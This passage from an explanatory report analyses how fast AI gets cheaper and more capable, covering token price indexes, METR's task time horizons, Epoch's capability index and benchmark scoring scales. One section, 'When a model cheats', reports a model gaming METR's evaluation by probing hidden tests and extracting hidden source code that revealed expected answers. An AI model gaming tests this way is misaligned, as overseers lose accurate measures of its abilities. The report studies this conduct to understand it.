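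List prices show the same split between old and new levels of ability. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost \$6.00 per million tokens and scored 56% on GPQA Diamond. Less than eight months later, in February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% and cost \$0.18, so the price of Sonnet's original score had fallen 33-fold. The new version of Sonnet that Anthropic had released in the meantime still cost \$6.00.

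### The average price across the market

All these estimates track the lowest price available. A statistical agency that wanted to include AI in its inflation figures would need an average across everything on the market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built such an index from the list prices of 86 providers.

Agencies normally follow the price of the same product from month to month. By that method, the price per token fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore gave each model a single ability score based on 64 benchmarks and estimated that the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or halved every 16 months.

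This is far slower than the decline Gundlach and colleagues found. Zhu's index counts every model equally, including expensive ones that hardly anyone buys. In a check on 56 models from 2025, prices for the same level of ability fell about 7-fold a year when Zhu counted each model equally and 21-fold when Zhu weighted them by use. That sample is too small to correct the main index, but it suggests that the tokens customers bought became cheaper much faster, on average, than the tokens on offer.

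The estimated fall in prices also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the older benchmarks showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated fall to about 30% a year, because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not only on which is better.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These are prices for a type of product, such as "the cheap model", whose ability rises with each new release.

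### The unsettled price of a completed task

The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu has since withdrawn that result. The direction of the trend depends on how many months of prices the analysis compares at a time.

| Months compared at a time | Period | Yearly change in price per task |
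|---|---|---|
| All together | April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise |
| 7 | September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise |
| 13 | March 2026 to July 2026 | 38% fall |

The 95% interval for each estimate includes both a rise and a fall. The main weakness is that the source of the data measured each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that number to all earlier months. Zhu now claims only that the price per token, adjusted for ability, fell several times faster than the agencies' usual method would show. How fast it fell remains uncertain, and Zhu cannot answer the question about completed tasks with these data.

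A newer Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance across all models and reasoning-time settings. Zhu reports that they found this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though Zhu's own per-task data include too few of the cheapest models to test the figure. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar rate for mathematics. For a buyer who compares prices across models, the most credible range is therefore a fall of roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, which includes Altman's tenfold figure.

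### Where the savings come from

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides the technical part of the decline into cheaper computing, software that runs a model of a given size with less work, and improvements that let a smaller model do the job of a larger one. A seller's profit margin comes on top:

$$\text{price per answer} = \frac{\text{operations per answer}}{\text{operations per dollar}} \times \text{markup}$$

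Smaller models have probably contributed most to the fall in price. GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, cost \$60 per million tokens in 2021 and scored 43.9% on MMLU. In September 2024 a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost \$0.08. The price fell 750-fold while the number of parameters fell 58-fold. If the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, better chips, better software and lower margins together account for the remaining factor of 13.

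Training a small model on extra text, or to imitate a larger one, takes additional computing up front. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computing per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of users' savings therefore comes from developers spending more on training, which is worthwhile only if enough people use the model.

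The software that runs a model for users saves work without changing what the model can do. It can store intermediate results for text the model has already read, and it can have a small model draft the next few tokens for the large one to check all at once. Storing numbers in fewer bits also helps, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that the gains from shorter numbers might run out, which would slow the fall in prices.

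Competition is harder to measure, because companies don't publish their margins. Gundlach and colleagues compared prices across the whole market with prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many firms sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than its costs. If prices fall faster across the whole market than for open models, shrinking margins may explain the difference. The table multiplies the team's estimates together.

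| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Smaller models, better training and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The technical gain is almost the same on both benchmarks, but the figures for competition differ widely. Each competition figure is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, so the difference may be chance. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also found smaller and steadier price falls among open models. It suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of proprietary ones around May 2024. Epoch AI looked for evidence that lower margins had driven the decline and found nothing clear. If a company sells below cost to win customers, these methods also count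 the lower price as progress.

### Counting the chips twice

The 5.3-fold yearly fall in price for GPQA Diamond already includes a factor of about 1.4 for better hardware. Multiplying it by 1.49, Epoch AI's figure for the yearly gain in computing per dollar, therefore counts hardware gains twice. The result would be 7.9 times as many answers per dollar every year. Over five years, the correct total would be about 4,200-fold and the mistaken one 31,000-fold.

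The chip trend can be multiplied by the 3.2-fold gain from smaller models, training and software, because the team removed hardware from that figure. Multiplying effective compute by the fall in prices, however, counts some improvements twice, because effective compute's threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency consists largely of the same improvements that let small models catch up with large ones. Budget growth is separate from the fall in prices, so a company that doubles its spending while prices fall 5.3-fold gets 10.6 times as many answers.

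### Flat prices in 2026

Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026 and was about level over the seven months to July. Half of the earlier decline came in just two of its 18 months, so a flat stretch may mean little. But this one coincided with the sharp rise in AI chip rents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate from May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Sellers were still competing on price, though. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

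More expensive computing would slow the fall in the price of a fixed level of AI ability, but wouldn't necessarily stop it. If computing became 50% more expensive over a year while the other gains on GPQA Diamond continued as before, the cost of a given score would still fall about 2.5-fold.

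## METR's time horizon: the length of task a model can complete

A test score cannot keep doubling, because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids this problem by measuring ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

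The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work on its own. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

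### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, a person takes three seconds to spot which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program for testing stock trades so that it runs 30 times faster on a GPU takes eight hours.

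METR first timed people on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts that totaled about 2,500 hours, mostly by contractors with around five years of experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the n-th root of the product of n times). One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average.

Then each model tries every task about eight times, with tools for running commands and reading the results, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

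$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. The curve is S-shaped on a log scale of task length, but it describes a single model, so it doesn't show whether progress over time will level off.

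For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. According to METR's figures, its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The two horizons together imply a β of about 0.6 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
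| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 81% on a one-hour task to 50% on a 12-hour task, so a small change in how often it succeeds changes the horizon a lot.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). That rate gives 3.5 doublings in two years, which is enough to meet the popular claim.

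### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, so values published before then aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
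| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026, added in May | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | after |

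The mistake was a term in the fit that penalised steep curves. METR (2026) explained in a research note that this made every curve a little too flat. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models by up to 20% and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the January figures slightly overstate growth. They imply 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which makes the doubling time roughly 5% longer.

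The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the specific number literally. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. This overlap makes the two models look harder to rank than they are, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and a suite that is too easy raises every horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. But the suite has too few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models well. In a progress report covering February 2026, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

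### How the starting date changes the doubling time

The same January data give three very different rates, depending on the first model included. The last column uses each rate to project growth from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, about one month of full-time work.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Doublings in two years, new suite | Horizon reaches one month of work |
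|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.7 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 5.6 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 8.2 | January 2027 |

(METR didn't run the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the first row uses their old values.)

Progress probably did speed up. In the 2025 paper, o3 was already further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. Reinforcement learning became a major part of training at about the same time, and METR's tasks suit it because a program can check the results. But the fastest estimated rate is also based on the least data. The 2025 paper had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and the slope of a line fitted to so few points over a short period changes a good deal if one of them changes.

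Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models were the same, and METR thinks the added tasks have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. This revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

A crude check uses only the first and last points of the post-2023 series. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.5 months. Others have since published similar estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic wrote of a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (2026). For the years since 2023, a doubling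 time of four to four and a half months is easier to defend than 89 days.

### Why small gains in accuracy make tasks so much longer

An exponentially growing horizon doesn't require anything inside the model to grow exponentially. As with the 100-step tasks in the section on scaling laws, suppose that a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability q finishes n steps with probability q<sup>n</sup>, which falls to one half at

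$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \approx \frac{0.69}{1 - q}$$

A model with a 99% chance of success per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the score would rise by less than one percentage point, which a reader could easily mistake for a plateau.

In the formula, the length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate every four months also doubles the length in that time. If accuracy instead rises by the same number of percentage points in each period, the length grows faster than exponentially. At 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing about 7, 8, 11, 17 and 34 steps, and at 100% there would be no limit.

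Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested it on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words each turn and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. Large models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step wasn't constant, because a model became more likely to make mistakes once the text it was reading included its earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

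Ord applied the idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then halves with each additional horizon's length of task:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes means an 18% chance of failure per minute of human work, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours means about 0.1%. This fall in the failure rate describes the same progress as the 205-fold growth in the horizon, but it sounds more like an improvement in reliability than a huge increase in ability.

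A constant failure rate is too simple to fit the data closely. It implies that a model's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth as long, and the gap is even wider for Opus 4.6.

| Required success rate | Opus 4.6's horizon with a constant failure rate | With METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
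| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure depended only on length, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

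Real agents can also correct their mistakes, which the step model rules out. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31, an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Some of the growth in the horizon therefore comes from recovering after errors as well as making fewer of them.

### Too few long tasks

In the January suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite have estimated times. The paper's own refit suggests that a tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less progress than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

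METR has tested how much this matters, mostly on Opus 4.6, since it was the model closest to the edge of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Public tasks left out and task lengths corrected | 5.3 hours |

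The strangest result is in the second row, where crediting the model with a better record on easy tasks than it had lowers its horizon by a quarter. The fitted curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so Opus 4.6's occasional failures on them flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

The correction for task lengths addresses a different bias, the tendency of noisy data to exaggerate the largest values. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's list says. METR found that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. It has limited confidence in the result, because the extra noise sometimes made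 no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler test, which counts no task as longer than eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because METR times only the people who succeed, and on long tasks that is often fewer than half. Those who give up might have needed much longer, so some long tasks may be harder than their listed length suggests. When Kwa and colleagues measured the contractors by the same method as the models, their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to work for up to eight hours. The team thinks this figure is too low because its bonus scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks and move on.

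The public tasks are the 15% of the suite whose text or solutions anyone can read, so they might have been in a model's training data. Most models score about the same without them. Opus 4.6's score drops because it did extremely well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

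All these alternatives lie within or at the edge of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lowest value in the table would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. If the older models' horizons stayed the same, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would lengthen from 4.5 months to 5.3 months. The horizon would still double 4.5 times in two years.

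### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises a larger objection, that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. A program scores every task, so each one needs a clear criterion of success. The tasks require no coordination with other people or agents, the environment rarely changes while the model works, and a single mistake seldom causes the model to fail.

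METR's first reply is that models do worse on messy work but still improve at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length, but improved on both at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to look beyond software at other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR reports that these fields show similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

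The time horizon can be far shorter in practice. METR gave its contractors five real problems from its own code and compared them with the employees who maintain that code. One repair took an employee five minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long because they had to learn things the employees already knew. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the employees' times would predict. If the same ratio held for long tasks, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. Five problems from one codebase are thin evidence for a conversion rate, but METR itself advises readers to interpret the horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, rather than an experienced employee.

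The source of the human task times can also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, using other engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take someone familiar with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too short mainly for the easiest repairs, so the results understated early models' horizons and overstated the growth since then.

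In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes METR's growth rate. Using figures OpenAI has released on how its own staff use AI, he reports that the length of real research task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extending METR's trend would predict. This is harder for METR to answer than the complaint about level, because METR's evidence that models improve equally fast on messy tasks still comes from tasks that a program can score. But five months is short even compared with the January data, and the mix of work that employees give a model changes as the model improves.

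METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the exponential trend has the best support on tasks where a program can check the result, and it would be a mistake to apply the same doubling time to choosing a research direction.

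### Half the time, or four times in five

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point to measure, though few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR argues that a stricter threshold shifts the trend line down without changing its slope. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes is about the same as the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier. A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time was therefore roughly a year behind the headline 50% figure. Failures also matter less when the user can spot them easily. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard a bad attempt and ask for another, but someone who has to check ten hours of work by hand may save no time.

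METR publishes no horizon for 99% reliability. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one or two faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. In the earlier table, two reasonable curves through the same 50% point give 20 seconds and 10 minutes, which differ by a factor of 30. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, which is plausible given the match between the 50% and 80% trends, but nobody has measured it.

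### When a model cheats

By mid-2026, scoring had become a source of uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard tools. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task forbids. In one task, the model included code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

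METR's reviewers normally check suspicious attempts by hand and re-score them. This model made so many that its horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. Counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The highest figure is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

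### AISI's horizon for cyber tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cybersecurity task models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, close to METR's long-run doubling time of six and a half to seven months. The comparison is partly independent because AISI uses its own tasks and its own estimates of how long experts need for them.

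By May 2026 the newest models had risen above AISI's earlier trend, just as recent models lie above METR's long-run line. Two organisations using different tasks saw growth speed up at about the same time, so the change in METR's suite is less likely to explain the whole acceleration. This agreement has limits because programs can check success in cybersecurity about as easily as in software, and developers train models heavily on both.

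## The same progress measured by indexes, test scores and economic use

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, grows exponentially, but on other scales the same models improve along a straight line or an S-curve. The table compares the time horizons of five models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

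| Model | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI | Points since GPT-4 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 4.1 | 141.8 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 5.9 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 6.4 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 7.7 | 155.0 | 28.8 | 3.7 |

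The horizons of the two Opus models include METR's correction of March 2026; the other three predate it. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 205-fold and the ECI rose by 29 points. The ECI rose about four points for each doubling of the horizon, so it behaves much like the logarithm of the horizon. The same progress will probably look steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a linear-scale chart of METR's horizons.

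### How Epoch builds the index

Testing companies use item-response theory to compare people who answered different questions. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability. AI researchers have a similar problem, because each benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. GPT-2 and many better models would score 0% on FrontierMath, while the strongest models all get nearly full marks on older tests.

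*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on the old one, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the new one, which puts it two units below. The new benchmark is therefore three units harder. Model Y has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so it is two units more capable than X and should score about 95% on the old test. With enough overlapping results, a computer can place all models and benchmarks on one scale. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on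 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Standard item-response theory works with individual questions, but the team used each benchmark's average score because question-by-question results often weren't available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model's answers had changed.

The formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line over time. But the size of a unit depends on the formula's exact shape, which is an assumption. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

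### What a point means

According to an appendix in *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

Converting ECI points to time horizons gives them a more practical meaning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The fitted formula then implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, close to the four in the table above.

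A single number hides differences between skills. The same paper found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Small gaps in the index also mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, but the 90% interval for each is about six points wide.

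### Faster progress since 2024

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The rise since September 2024 has been nearly linear. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of just under 15 points a year.

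Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* used a different dividing line, April 2024, and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 afterwards. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, compared with 40% for METR's horizon from October 2024. Epoch makes this comparison using the logarithm of the horizon, as its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains. A 40% acceleration on that scale means the doubling time fell by about 29%.

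Short pauses are common even on this fairly straight line. In Epoch's data, no model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5, while the trend line rose another 2.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in September, according to Epoch, compared with the trend line's prediction of 165.3 (90% interval 162 to 171).

The evidence for a sudden acceleration in 2024 is weaker than the evidence for fast growth since then. When *Rosetta Stone* tested its method on simulated data without any acceleration, the method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95, slightly below the paper's threshold of 2. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, at which reasoning models are particularly good. METR's similar result adds some support, but its tasks favour many of the same skills.

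### Why percentage scores form S-curves

Benchmark scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. When a test is far too hard, models can improve a great deal without solving any of it. Scores climb quickly as models become able to answer most of the questions, then flatten when only the hardest or faulty ones are left. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

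The best model's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set the new high, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so the correction may explain a small part of the gain.

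The underlying progress is easier to see in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the logarithm of the odds had risen by the same amount every month between those two scores, the best model would have solved 18% of the problems after three months, 48% after six, 79% after nine and 94% after twelve. The percentage scores would have looked like a breakthrough followed by a plateau, even though the log odds improved steadily.

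The number of doublings between the same two scores also depends on the measure. The share of problems solved doubled 4.3 times, the share missed halved 5.3 times, and the odds of success doubled 9.6 times. All three figures are correct, but quoting one without saying what it measures would be misleading.

The choice of scale can even reverse a conclusion about the direction of a trend, as it does for scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September under the foundation's standard conditions.

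| Measure of progress per month | March to July | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7 | 24 |
| Doublings of the score | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Rise in the natural logarithm of the odds | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Progress more than tripled in speed when measured in percentage points, slowed by about half when measured in doublings of the score, and hardly changed when measured in log-odds. Three scores are too few to establish a trend on any scale. Test conditions also mattered more than several weeks of progress, since Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

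In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that looking for speed-ups and extending trend lines "doesn't actually tell you anything real unless the scores have natural units", and most scores don't. That goes a little too far, because a trend in arbitrary units can still predict the next score in the same units, as the ECI trend did for Astra. But it can't show how much more useful the next model will be.

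### Sudden jumps from smooth progress

The choice of metric caused a dispute before reasoning models existed. In 2022 several researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", meaning that small models failed completely at certain tasks and larger ones suddenly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

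Suppose a model must write a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they re-scored arithmetic answers by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the whole answer seemed to jump with model size, but scores improved smoothly when they gave partial credit. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, one that gave credit only for an exact match and another that gave credit only for choosing the right option.

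The team also created apparent jumps on purpose by applying strict metrics to image-recognition networks that had been improving smoothly. Strict metrics can still be appropriate. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the person dialling it sees a real jump when the last digit is corrected.

### From human time to difficulty

Hours are natural units, which is the main advantage of METR's measure. But METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They wrote the chance p that a model j completes a task of length t as

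$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where a is the model's ability, β is a constant and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to be any smooth curve that never falls. In a second, more detailed model, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allowed related tasks to resemble each other.

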